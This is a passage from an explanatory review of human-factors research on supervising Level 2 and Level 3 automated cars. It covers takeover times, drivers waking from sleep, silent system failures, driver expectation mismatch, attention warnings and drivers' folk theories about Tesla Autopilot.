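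The times below are counted from the takeover, not from the car's request. The drivers' eyes settled on the road after about two seconds. Pupil size, which reflects mental effort, took about six seconds to settle, steering about eight, and speed eight to ten. Heart rate took more than ten seconds, and skin conductance, a measure of arousal, had not settled when the observation ended.

Adding the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives a total of roughly 11 to 13 seconds from the request until the driver is steering steadily at a steady speed, though this combines results from different experiments. Some of the delay may also have come from the driving tasks rather than from recovering from automation. The drivers took over to deal with pedestrian crossings, change lanes at a complicated junction, pass a school and park, and anyone doing these things would turn the wheel and change speed.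 Steering might settle sooner on a straight motorway.

It could also settle before the driver is really back in control. In research that Gruden and colleagues summarise, drivers said "stable" once they felt fully able to drive, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. In another experiment they cite, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over.

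Drivers' awareness of traffic is harder to measure than their steering, but where they look gives some indication of it. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to watch the road ahead as much as they would in normal manual driving. During those 15 seconds, a driver can keep the car in its lane without knowing about a motorcycle coming up behind.

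### Waking the driver

Level 3 drivers are not supposed to sleep, but some will. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied 24 volunteers who had slept for about four hours the night before. They came to a simulator in the evening, lay back at 45 degrees and tried to nap for 20, 40 or 60 minutes while the car drove. Then the backrest rose, a warning tone sounded and a voice told them they had 30 seconds to take over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. After 30 seconds, the car would stop.

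The sleepers took 16.4 seconds on average (standard deviation 6.4) to take over, about four times the 3.95-second average that Zhang and colleagues found for takeovers with little urgency. The comparison is rough, because the sleepers had to come upright first and knew they had half a minute. But it suggests that people are much slower to take over after sleeping than after reading.

How quickly volunteers took over was a poor guide to how well they then drove. Those who woke from the lightest stage of sleep took clearly longer to respond than those who were already awake, while those who woke from deeper sleep did not. Yet it was the deeper sleepers who made more driving errors over the following minutes. Their brain activity still showed the slow waves typical of sleep, and their hearts beat about 9.5 times a minute faster than those of volunteers who had been awake. Tomzig and colleagues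 suspect that stress made them rush the takeover. The volunteers took over on a straight road without traffic, which is about as easy as a takeover can be.

Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty, which is longer than a driver could reasonably be given to respond to a takeover request. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer resumed duty less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were hurt in the incident that followed. Investigators named sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, as the main cause.

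### Ten seconds, and then a stop

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. It originally limited them to 60 km/h. As Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain, a 2022 amendment allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but only if the car can change lanes while bringing itself to a safe stop. The regulation also sets the ten-second minimum for a takeover request, or "transition demand" in the regulation's terms.

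Judging by the experiments, ten seconds is more than enough for the first control action, and it is longer than most of the time budgets researchers have recommended. It is a little short for regaining steady control, if that takes roughly 11 to 13 seconds in total. It is far too short for someone who has been asleep. The average in the sleep study was a standard deviation above ten seconds, so most of those takeovers probably took longer than that.

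To give the driver ten seconds' notice, the car must detect a problem 167 metres ahead at 60 km/h and 361 metres ahead at 130 km/h. This is feasible for a tunnel or the end of the permitted stretch of road, because both are on the map, but the car must still handle sudden obstacles itself.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain in an earlier draft of their study that if conditions go beyond the operational design domain, the car must request a takeover, perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, or do both. If the driver does not respond, the car should therefore stop rather than drive on with no one in control.

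This makes slow responses much less dangerous. Suppose the cars in a large fleet make a million takeover requests a year and drivers respond too late to 12 in every 1,000, as in the log-normal example above. A working fallback would result in 12,000 unplanned stops instead of up to 12,000 uncontrolled cars.

But the fallback manoeuvre does not remove the need for a human. A car that stops in its own lane on a motorway obstructs the traffic behind it, and someone then has to drive it away or get help. The driver must still respond to some vehicle failures, such as a burst tyre. If the car could always reach a safe stop, it would be a Level 4 car and would not need a driver as its fallback. At Level 3, the manoeuvre is best understood as protection against the driver's failures.

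### Outside the simulator

Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants may take over more slowly in a simulator because they know they can't get hurt and feel less need to hurry. The available comparisons are consistent with this. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments. However, the drivers, cars and situations were all different, so the simulator may not explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may still correctly show what makes drivers faster or slower, even if the exact times are wrong.

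Simulator experiments also tend to repeat a small set of hazards. For example, one well-known model of takeover time came from six experiments that all used two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested how much the hazard matters. Their volunteers encountered either a crash scene or a pedestrian while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory task. The hazard affected their driving more than the task did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, and crash scenes to faster and steadier ones.

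This is consistent with the finding about phones, because neither extra task required holding a device. It also means that a time budget based on crashed cars may not suit a pedestrian, who might stop, turn back or start to run. Azimi and colleagues also used a simulator, so their results can't show how drivers behave on a real road.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested handovers on public roads with eight professional assessors from the Dutch driving-test authority. They used a "Wizard of Oz" car, which seems to drive itself but has a hidden human driver. Each assessor sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and pedals and a screen showing the view ahead, and took over by pressing two buttons. In traffic jams, the assessors received 54 non-urgent requests to take over and 34 urgent ones.

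These drives showed two things that many simulator experiments leave out. The first is that drivers want to know why the car is asking. The experimenters sometimes issued requests at random, and assessors who saw nothing unusual on the road began to look for a cause. One assessor wondered whether they had missed something. In a simulator, the driver can often see that an obstacle in the lane prompted the request, but a driver on a real road may use part of the time available for taking over to look for a hazard that isn't there.

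The second is that drivers also take over without being asked. The assessors did so 43 times, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up traffic. They were acting more out of courtesy and concern for traffic flow than for safety, and the car would have had no reason to request these takeovers.

The assessors also kept checking the mirrors and the traffic, much as a Level 2 driver should. This is weaker evidence about Level 3 than it seems, because they had to describe their thoughts aloud, which would help keep anyone alert, and their job requires vigilance. One admitted that ordinary drivers would probably check the mirrors less. The two versions of the study also describe the instructions differently. In the later version, the assessors did not have to watch the road and only needed to be ready to take over. In the earlier draft by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, their "primary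 task was to monitor the system". If they were told that, the instruction would help explain why they kept checking.

The study has no takeover times. It also cannot show how well the assessors would have driven after taking over, because the hidden driver controlled the car throughout. It is useful mainly as a description of what skilled people try to do in those seconds.

All this research is limited by its design, because the car almost always detects that it needs help and alerts the driver. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from conditions with a takeover request. In direct comparisons, drivers who got no request took only about 0.6 seconds longer on average, but that figure is a poor guide to silent failures because it again leaves out anyone who did not respond at all.

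## Experiments on failures the car does not announce

Researchers have studied silent failures much less than announced handovers. Silent failures are difficult to study because they have to surprise the volunteer, and most people are only fully surprised the first time.

### Thirty good minutes, then an obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed a second, robot-controlled XC90 at up to 70 km/h around a rural test track in Sweden with no other traffic. Test software made the participant's car drive almost perfectly. Participants had to supervise the car and knew they could steer or brake at any time.

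After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The supervising driver was then about 60 metres, or three seconds, from the object. It had been visible earlier for a few seconds, from a crest further back, before the car in front hid it again.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car was "designed to be capable of driving itself during the whole drive" but asked them to supervise it anyway. The car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit an obstacle. Only one driver steered before the car braked. Sixteen felt no impulse to intervene, most often because they trusted the car. Before the obstacle appeared, eleven of the 30 had taken their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one had gazed at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. One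 was asleep when it appeared.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake, so a driver who did nothing would hit the object. The researchers also tried harder to keep people supervising. In the second experiment, 16 drivers read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility, and a dashboard warning appeared if they looked away for too long. In the third, 60 drivers had half an hour of training, usually some days beforehand, with videos of situations they would have to handle. The trainers told them that the car did not detect objects on the road. Half of these drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

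| Instructions | Hands on the wheel required | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | No | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | No | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. The reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, drivers in these two experiments looked ahead 93% of the time on average, compared with 76% in the first. The crash rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%, and the groups of 15 are too small to rank.

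Three seconds is short, but it was enough for most people. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier motorway example, a car at 70 km/h needs about 56 metres to stop, so a driver with 60 metres available could hardly hesitate. Swerving takes less room, and most drivers swerved, while only six of the 76 braked.

### Seeing the hazard and waiting for the car

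Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but wrongly expects the car to deal with it. They compare it to a ball that falls between two players because each thinks the other will catch it. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer, but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

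To break down the drivers' response times, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers. They timed the first sign of surprise, when the driver's hands reached the wheel, and when steering began. They also grouped the drivers by how much they said afterwards they had trusted the car to handle the object. All 21 crashes were among the 46 drivers with high trust. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in between crashed.

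Drivers in both groups typically first looked surprised about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, after the glimpse from the crest. But the typical low-trust driver started to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. The groups noticed something unusual equally early but differed in how long they then waited, which is the pattern an expectation mismatch would produce. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, ten never steered, and seven of those ten never touched the wheel.

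Pipkorn and colleagues explain the waiting in terms of looming, the rate at which an approaching object grows in the driver's view. People driving by hand brake or steer when an object looms more than they predicted. Someone who expects the car to brake expects the looming to stop soon, so they tolerate more of it before acting. This fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which drivers whose adaptive cruise control failed silently behind a braking car braked later than drivers using plain cruise control, which never brakes for traffic.

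Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not measurably help. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training without it, and the hands-on group did not steer earlier. But groups of 30 can reveal only a large difference. By a rough calculation, these results are compatible with anything from a fall of 16 percentage points in the crash rate to a rise of 29. It is clearer that holding the wheel is not enough to prevent a crash, because seven of the nine hands-on drivers who crashed had their hands on it in the last 15 seconds.

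Looking away may have contributed more to the crashes than "eyes on threat" in the original paper's subtitle suggests. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away from the road at least once during the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who didn't crash. Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the final two seconds, so nearly everyone who crashed was looking towards the object by then. Some of them may have started to deal with it later than the drivers who didn't crash.

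How people supervised the car during the preceding half hour also helped predict whether they would crash. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) identified three patterns associated with crashing among 54 of the drivers: looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at the centre of it, and responding slowly to attention reminders. Looking too little was the most common pattern, found in 70% of those who crashed. A camera that only checks whether the eyes point forwards would not flag a driver who stares at the centre of the road. An algorithm that combined the three patterns was very good at picking out the drivers who crashed, but it might do less well with people other than the few dozen whose data Tivesten and colleagues used to develop it.

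The explanation based on trust is uncertain, partly because the researchers asked about trust after the drive. A person who had just hit a garbage bag might well say that they had trusted the car, to explain why they hadn't moved. Pipkorn and colleagues also accept that they have shown an association and not a cause. The same caution applies to their finding that 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

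Some drivers also said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target would probably have been harmless. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had chosen not to intervene. Presumably fewer people would take that chance on a public road.

The three experiments had nobody drive the same route by hand, so they can't show how many drivers would have hit the object in an ordinary car. Victor and colleagues say the other 55 drivers avoided it easily, which suggests the number would have been small.

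### Drifting off a bend

A car can also start steering wrongly without warning the driver. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested this on 20 staff and students of the University of Leeds in a simulator without motion. In each 15-second trial, the car drove itself round a bend at 29 km/h. After several seconds the researchers added a small constant error to its steering, so that it began to drift towards the edge of the road. The driver took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Each person did 192 trials, and in half of them also had to count particular letters in a stream of spoken letters.

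The researchers measured time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the edge if nobody did anything. Call its value at the start of the failure *F*. This describes how severe the failure is, and it ranged from 2.2 seconds to almost 20. The value when the driver takes over, *T*, is the safety margin that remains, so the reaction time is *F* − *T*. Without the memory task, the average margin was roughly

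*T* = 0.33 + 0.36 × *F*

If the car would leave the road in 2.2 seconds, the average driver reacts after 1.1 seconds and has 1.1 left. If it would take 4.7 seconds, the driver reacts after 2.7 and has 2.0 left. Each extra second therefore adds only 0.36 seconds to the margin, because the driver reacts 0.64 seconds later. Drivers also take longer over announced handovers when they have more time, but in those cases an alert has prompted them to take over.

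The memory task reduced the margin by about a tenth of a second and made response times roughly 10% more variable. Drivers doing the task also steered back about 12% less strongly than they would have without it at the same margin. These effects are small, but Zhang and colleagues had found no significant delay from such tasks in announced takeovers. Mole and colleagues could detect a small effect because they repeated nearly identical failures many times.

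About 61% of the variability in the predicted safety margin came from differences between responses by the same driver, and only about 35% from differences between drivers. If this holds on the road, a company could screen out everyone with slow average reactions and still have most of the variability left.

Drivers in the simulator left the road only nine times. To estimate how often this might happen among a wider group of drivers, Mole and colleagues used their statistical model to generate imaginary drivers. They counted a response as too late if it left a margin of less than half a second. For a failure that would take the car off the road in two seconds, they predicted that 1.3% of drivers would respond too late, or 4.4% of drivers who were also doing the memory task. For gradual failures, which allow more than four seconds, the predicted rates were about 0.5% and 1.5%.

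Failures of around two seconds are quite possible. Suppose a car stops turning on a bend and goes straight on. The distance it travels before its centre crosses the edge of the lane is approximately

√(2 × radius of the bend × half the lane width)

On a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres and a lane 3.65 metres wide, this comes to 43 metres, or 1.6 seconds at 60 mph. On a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres it is 85 metres, or 2.7 seconds at 70 mph.

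The participants knew a failure was coming, but drivers on a real road would not. To allow for this, Mole and colleagues added one second to the response time, the difference Zhang and colleagues found between a first takeover and a second. The predicted share of failures in which the car left the lane then rose above 75% on both bends.

That alarming figure follows mostly from arithmetic. On the rural bend, subtracting a second for surprise and the half-second margin from 1.6 seconds leaves drivers a tenth of a second to notice the failure and respond. The second for surprise comes mainly from experiments in which the car asked for help, and a silent steering failure may not delay people by as much. Including it raises the estimated share of drivers who would leave the lane from a few percent to most of them.

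### Drivers who coped

Drivers did much better on a real highway. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive a car with a simulated hands-free Level 2 system at around 65 to 70 mph near Phoenix, Arizona. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat had a second set of pedals and a switch that made the car drift suddenly towards the hard shoulder. Each participant experienced the drift twice, first with an urgent warning and then without one.

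Every driver steered back, and the safety driver never had to act first. The 18 drivers with usable videos reacted within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. They reacted faster with the warning, even though the drift without one always came second, after they had had some practice. Several cars still crossed the lane marking with one wheel, and some drivers steered back so strongly that the safety driver helped to steady the car.

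In interviews afterwards, eight of the 18 said the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving. These eight grabbed the wheel as promptly as the others. In the Volvo experiments, by contrast, drivers' beliefs about the car were closely associated with whether they crashed.

The most likely explanation is that a steering error changes the car's movement at once. The driver feels a sideways pull, sees the lane shift, and can tell that the car shouldn't be heading for a concrete wall without knowing what the system is planning. A car that fails to brake keeps moving as before, so the driver may not be able to tell the failure from normal driving until it is too late to meet the time condition.

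One of Victor and colleagues' own results complicates this explanation. Halfway through their second experiment, the car drifted slowly into the lane to the left, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. The car took 8 to 18 seconds to return by itself. With no traffic on the track, these drivers may have seen no danger, or taken the drift for a deliberate lane change. Mole and colleagues also found slower reactions to gradual drifts than to sharp ones. So drivers' reactions may depend less on whether the fault is in the steering or the braking than on whether it is abrupt and obviously dangerous.

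The Phoenix study also did not test inattentive drivers, although inattention is one of the main things that can go wrong with supervision. For safety, and to keep conditions consistent, the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention and no other vehicle was in the way. The automated stretches lasted about ten minutes each, and participants drove the U-turns between them by hand, so they had less time to become bored or complacent than the Volvo drivers. Witt and colleagues work for BMW, though an independent institute carried out the drives. They claim only that an attentive driver can control a sudden steering error. Their results support that claim but don't show how often a driver will be attentive when such an error happens.

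### What people are told about the car

The Volvo training described the kind of obstacle the drivers later met, yet 16 of the 60 who received it crashed. Victor and colleagues suspect that half an hour of faultless driving overrode what the drivers had learned in class.

In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested the effect of expectations more directly by misinforming some participants. They modified the steering system of a 2015 Infiniti so that it could be more or less capable, and trained 96 people in Virginia to expect either the better or the worse version. Some participants drove the version they had been trained to expect, while others drove a better or worse one. They all drove on public roads first and then on a test track, where they spent some of the time texting or watching a video.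 Halfway through the track session, either the car left its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

Neither the training nor the car's actual ability affected how quickly people responded. On public roads, however, those who had been led to expect more took their hands off the wheel more often, even in the less capable car. When the slow vehicle appeared, several drivers relied on the adaptive cruise control to slow the car instead of braking themselves. They came from all the groups, including those who had been trained to expect little. The study had an average of only 12 people in each of its eight combinations of training, capability and event, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on response times.

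Experiencing a failure changed people's behaviour more clearly. Afterwards, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, although the trust they reported did not fall significantly. It's less clear that experiencing one kind of failure prepares a driver for another. The Volvo drivers who hit the garbage bag in the second experiment had all been in a car that drifted out of its lane 15 minutes earlier.

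### Predicting a bad takeover

If eyes and hands are poor guides to whether a driver will cope, the driver's first movements of the wheel and pedals may be better. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, built a model that uses these movements to predict how well the next few seconds will go. The model assumes a driver who is trying to drive well but has some human limitations. This driver misjudges distances, especially long ones, acts after a delay, and treats looming objects as urgent. The urgency is represented by a penalty of

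*c* × tanh(1/*τ*)

where *τ* is the estimated time until the car reaches the object and *c* is how strongly this particular driver reacts to looming. The penalty is close to zero for distant objects and rises towards *c* as the object gets near. The software keeps re-estimating *c*, the delay and the errors in judging distance from what the driver does.

Sun and colleagues tested the model with 41 people in a vehicle-in-the-loop experiment, which couples a vehicle to simulated traffic. The model identified more of the hazardous takeovers, and identified them earlier, than versions that did not adapt to the driver. A driver who is waiting for the car to brake would behave much like one with a low *c*, so the model might detect some expectation mismatches without representing what the driver expects. But it uses only what happens after the driver takes control, so it would have had no data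 on the ten Volvo drivers who hit the object without steering or braking.

### How much the experiments can show

The follow-up papers on the Volvo experiments re-examine the same drivers, so they do not independently confirm the 28% crash rate. Later work such as *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* independently supports the experiments' general finding that supervisors act late, but not any particular crash rate. In this simulator study, people drove both by hand and with hands-off Level 2 automation. With the automation on, they made their first relevant manoeuvre later and were closer in time to a collision when they did so. Most drivers anticipated hazards when driving by hand, but did so less when supervising. The Volvo experiments lacked this comparison with manual driving.

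Most of these experiments also contain far too many failures. Mole and colleagues' participants faced one in every 15-second trial. In two older simulator experiments by de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, with 24 and 27 people, participants had to intervene about every three minutes. A person who has to intervene that often stays alert and stops expecting the car to drive correctly, so these experiments probably underestimate the reaction time of a driver whose car last made a mistake months ago.

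Victor and colleagues avoided this by surprising each driver with a single obstacle after a long, uneventful drive, but this gave only one observation per person. If drivers vary as much between occasions as they did in the Leeds simulator, some of the 55 who avoided the object might have hit it on another day, and some of the 21 who hit it might have avoided it.

The cars are also old. Russell and colleagues used a 2015 model and Victor and colleagues a 2016 one, although the special software in the Volvo drove more reliably than the systems on sale at the time. A newer Level 2 car should overlook fewer stationary vehicles. But its driver will also have seen it brake correctly many more times before it overlooks one, which, according to Victor and colleagues, teaches people to wait. The experiments are too short to show which effect is larger. Even in Virginia, where the sessions were long,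 each participant spent only about four hours on the study, while an owner may supervise the same car for years.

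## Drivers on public roads: observation, interviews and crash rates

Researchers can choose when the car fails on a test track, but on public roads they have to wait for a failure, so they mostly record driving in which nothing goes wrong. These recordings are still useful because supervisors spend nearly all their time on such driving, and because some of the recordings cover weeks of use.

### Where drivers look

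The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has for years collected video and vehicle data from volunteers who drive partially automated cars in everyday life. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, a much-cited 2021 paper, is based on these recordings. Autopilot is Tesla's older Level 2 system, meant mainly for motorways. The paper covers 290 "epochs", short stretches of driving around a moment when someone switched Autopilot off. The Independent mistakenly reported these as 290 drivers. One driver can supply many epochs, so the results may come from far fewer than 290 people.

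The researchers modelled how long each glance lasted and where the driver looked next. They found that glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving. The longest and most frequent were downwards or towards the centre of the dashboard, for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. One such glance could use up the 2.1-second time budget in the earlier motorway example. Drivers also made fewer of the off-road glances that help with driving.

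All the epochs involved non-critical situations on highways, and in each one the driver was about to take over, so may have been paying more attention than usual. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* covers more of the trip, including the long stretches between switching Autopilot on and off, for 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after switching Autopilot on, the drivers glanced down and at the centre of the dashboard more often, and drove hands-free more. The vigilance decrement can't explain such an immediate change, because the drivers hadn't had time to get tired of watching the car. They seem to have relaxed as soon as it took over.

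Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when a hands-free system switched itself off, drivers looked at the road in shorter glances and kept switching between it and the instrument display, possibly to find out what had happened. The Dutch assessors in the handover study also looked for a reason when the car made random takeover requests. Drivers therefore give some of their attention to the car when they need to watch the road.

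People describe themselves as more attentive than these recordings suggest. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* reports an online survey in which drivers said they monitored their car's performance most of the time. The MIT recordings were of different drivers, so the survey does not prove that anyone misjudged their own behaviour.

### A month with Autopilot

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, ran the study jointly. Each participant had about an hour and a half of training, then used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

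These cars checked for attention by sensing whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If the driver wasn't, the central display showed a message and a flashing light. If the driver still did nothing, the car added sounds and eventually slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The researchers examined the driver's hands, eyes and activities from ten seconds before each warning sequence to ten seconds after it.

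| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Times Autopilot locked a driver out | 9 | 1 |

The drivers had learned the system's timing, and they let the first warning appear more often but rarely let it escalate. Around first-stage warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Glances away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, and so did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended.

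Mueller and colleagues conclude that warnings clearly change drivers' behaviour, and that fewer long lapses should mean fewer crashes. But they also conclude that drivers learn how long they can neglect the road before the car warns them, and use that time for something else. If a system allows 15 seconds without a hand on the wheel, drivers may learn that 14 seconds is acceptable.

The warnings also made drivers look away from the road to read the display. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage warning but only 56% during it. In about half of these cases, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but had not turned it enough for the sensor to detect it.

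The study can't show how attentive the drivers were over a whole trip, because it covers only the periods around warnings. In about a third of the first-stage warnings, the researchers could not tell where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts mostly shows how that driver changed. The drivers were all getting used to a new car as well as a new system, so an owner who has used Autopilot for three years may behave differently.

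### Sixteen thousand takeovers

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It covers 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, mostly in North America. The cars carried equipment based on openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people can add to their own cars. Openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips, and in the rest the equipment only recorded while the manufacturer's system drove. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and is centred on the moment the automation switched off.

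Drivers made about 60% of the takeovers to turn, change lane or stop at a light or sign. In these cases the driver was doing a part of the trip that the system couldn't do or that the driver preferred to do, so a raw count of takeovers greatly overstates how often people rescue a car from a mistake. Wang and Zhou excluded these takeovers, along with some unclear ones, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following the car in front.

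In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, they began before the system switched off. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake is a common way to switch the system off, so this is weak evidence of foresight.

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still approaching the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The 2,031 situations typically took about two seconds to resolve, and about a quarter had not resolved after five.

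A falling time to collision doesn't mean that the driver braked too late. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, time to collision begins to rise only when

*b* > *c*² / *s*

Suppose the gap is 40 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, so time to collision is 4 seconds. It will start rising at once only if the braking rate *b* is more than 2.5 metres per second squared. But steady braking at 1.25 is just enough to avoid hitting a vehicle that keeps its speed, because the driver can use the whole gap. A driver who brakes at 2 will see time to collision dip at first but will still finish 15 metres behind the other vehicle. The figures do show that an intervention needs room to take effect, even when the driver's foot is already on the brake.

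Wang and Zhou also tried to explain what prompts drivers to take over. They built a model of how people brake after taking control and used it to estimate how a human would have driven the second before. They then compared the car's actual looming, here the closing speed divided by the gap, with the model's. When actual looming was higher by 0.01 per second, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher. At a gap of 40 metres, that difference equals closing 0.4 metres per second faster. Drivers therefore seem to intervene partly when the car approaches something faster than they would have themselves. The effect is modest, and adding the difference in looming to a model that already included speed and looming barely improved the predictions.

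In a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, the most common situation was a rapid approach to a vehicle ahead, which accounted for 323 cases. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. These may have been silent failures that a person corrected, but the recordings cannot confirm this because they do not show what the manufacturer's software was tracking internally.

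All the clips show drivers who took over. Drivers who should have intervened but did not are missing, so the clips cannot show what share of failures drivers catch. They also cannot show what the car would have done if the driver had waited.

### Theories about a car that brakes for nothing

Manufacturers tell drivers little about how the system makes decisions, so drivers work out their own informal explanations, which researchers call folk theories. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) collected these theories by interviewing 16 American owners, 12 of whom drove Teslas. All had owned their cars for at least six months.

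Some of the drivers' theories contradict each other. One driver thought his car stopped in busy places because it sensed too many things at once. Another, who had driven across Montana and North Dakota, thought his stopped driving itself on empty roads because it had too little to sense. One man's car had swerved around a deer but driven straight through large boxes and potholes, so he concluded it recognised only certain objects. Another owner concluded that his car avoided only things that looked like traffic cones.

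Drivers found phantom braking, a sudden slowdown with no visible cause, harder to explain. One blamed the shadows of bridges over the motorway. Another wondered whether the front camera was producing an optical illusion of a hole in the road, but said he hadn't worked it out. People interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) tended to link phantom braking to Tesla's decision to stop using radar and rely on cameras. One said his car braked from 80 to about 40 mph on a clear day, and that he didn't use the system for about a month afterward.

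A folk theory can be wrong about the software and still help the driver. One owner in Perry and Ammari's study believed that his car stopped at the top of hills because it couldn't see the road beyond. Whether or not this is the true cause, he knows to be ready at the next hill. The bridge theory might help too, if the braking does happen near bridges. The optical-illusion theory is less useful because it gives the driver no place or condition to watch for.

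Folk theories can also give false reassurance. A driver whose car has avoided a deer may wait too long to take over when the car approaches a parked lorry. Owners have few safe ways to discover such a mistake, because they can't look up what the car had detected and the one clear test is to let it keep driving.

### Deciding when to step in

Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, an earlier version of Tesla's current system that drove on city streets as well as highways. She counted how often they mentioned different reasons for switching the automation off. They mentioned turns 186 times, objects and events on the road 149 times, and an expected system failure 138 times. The counts are based on certain words appearing close together in the transcripts. They measure what people talked about, which may not match how often each thing happened.

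Many drivers have rules for when to take over, such as in heavy rain, at complicated junctions, in roadworks or in crowded tourist areas. One of Perry and Ammari's interviewees watched for painted lines that ran underneath a concrete barrier at a construction site, because he had learned that his car would follow them. Some of Nordhoff's interviewees were quicker to take over on roads where they hadn't tried the system before. Rough predictions like these make supervision easier.

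Other drivers act when they feel the car is doing something a person would not do, such as creeping into a junction or starting a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. Some describe keeping a foot above the brake during such turns, which lets them brake sooner. But one owner in Perry and Ammari's study, who was ready to grab the wheel at every moment, found this exhausting.

Drivers also take over for social reasons, such as sparing nervous passengers, not annoying the driver behind, or avoiding the embarrassment of a pedestrian thinking the car's bad turn was theirs. Some takeovers are accidental, as when a driver brakes by reflex before a bend or grips the wheel a little too hard.

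Few of these drivers can know afterwards whether they were right to intervene. One of Nordhoff's interviewees said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." A cautious driver gets no evidence that the caution was necessary and may gradually stop being cautious.

The interviews show that people catch many errors. Nordhoff's interviewees describe stopping their cars from running a stop sign, pulling out in front of traffic or steering into the next lane. These errors were easy to recognise and fairly frequent, so drivers expected them. But 91% of her interviewees were men, and she recruited them through online forums and social media, where enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. People are also more likely to report errors they caught than those they never noticed.

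### After an update

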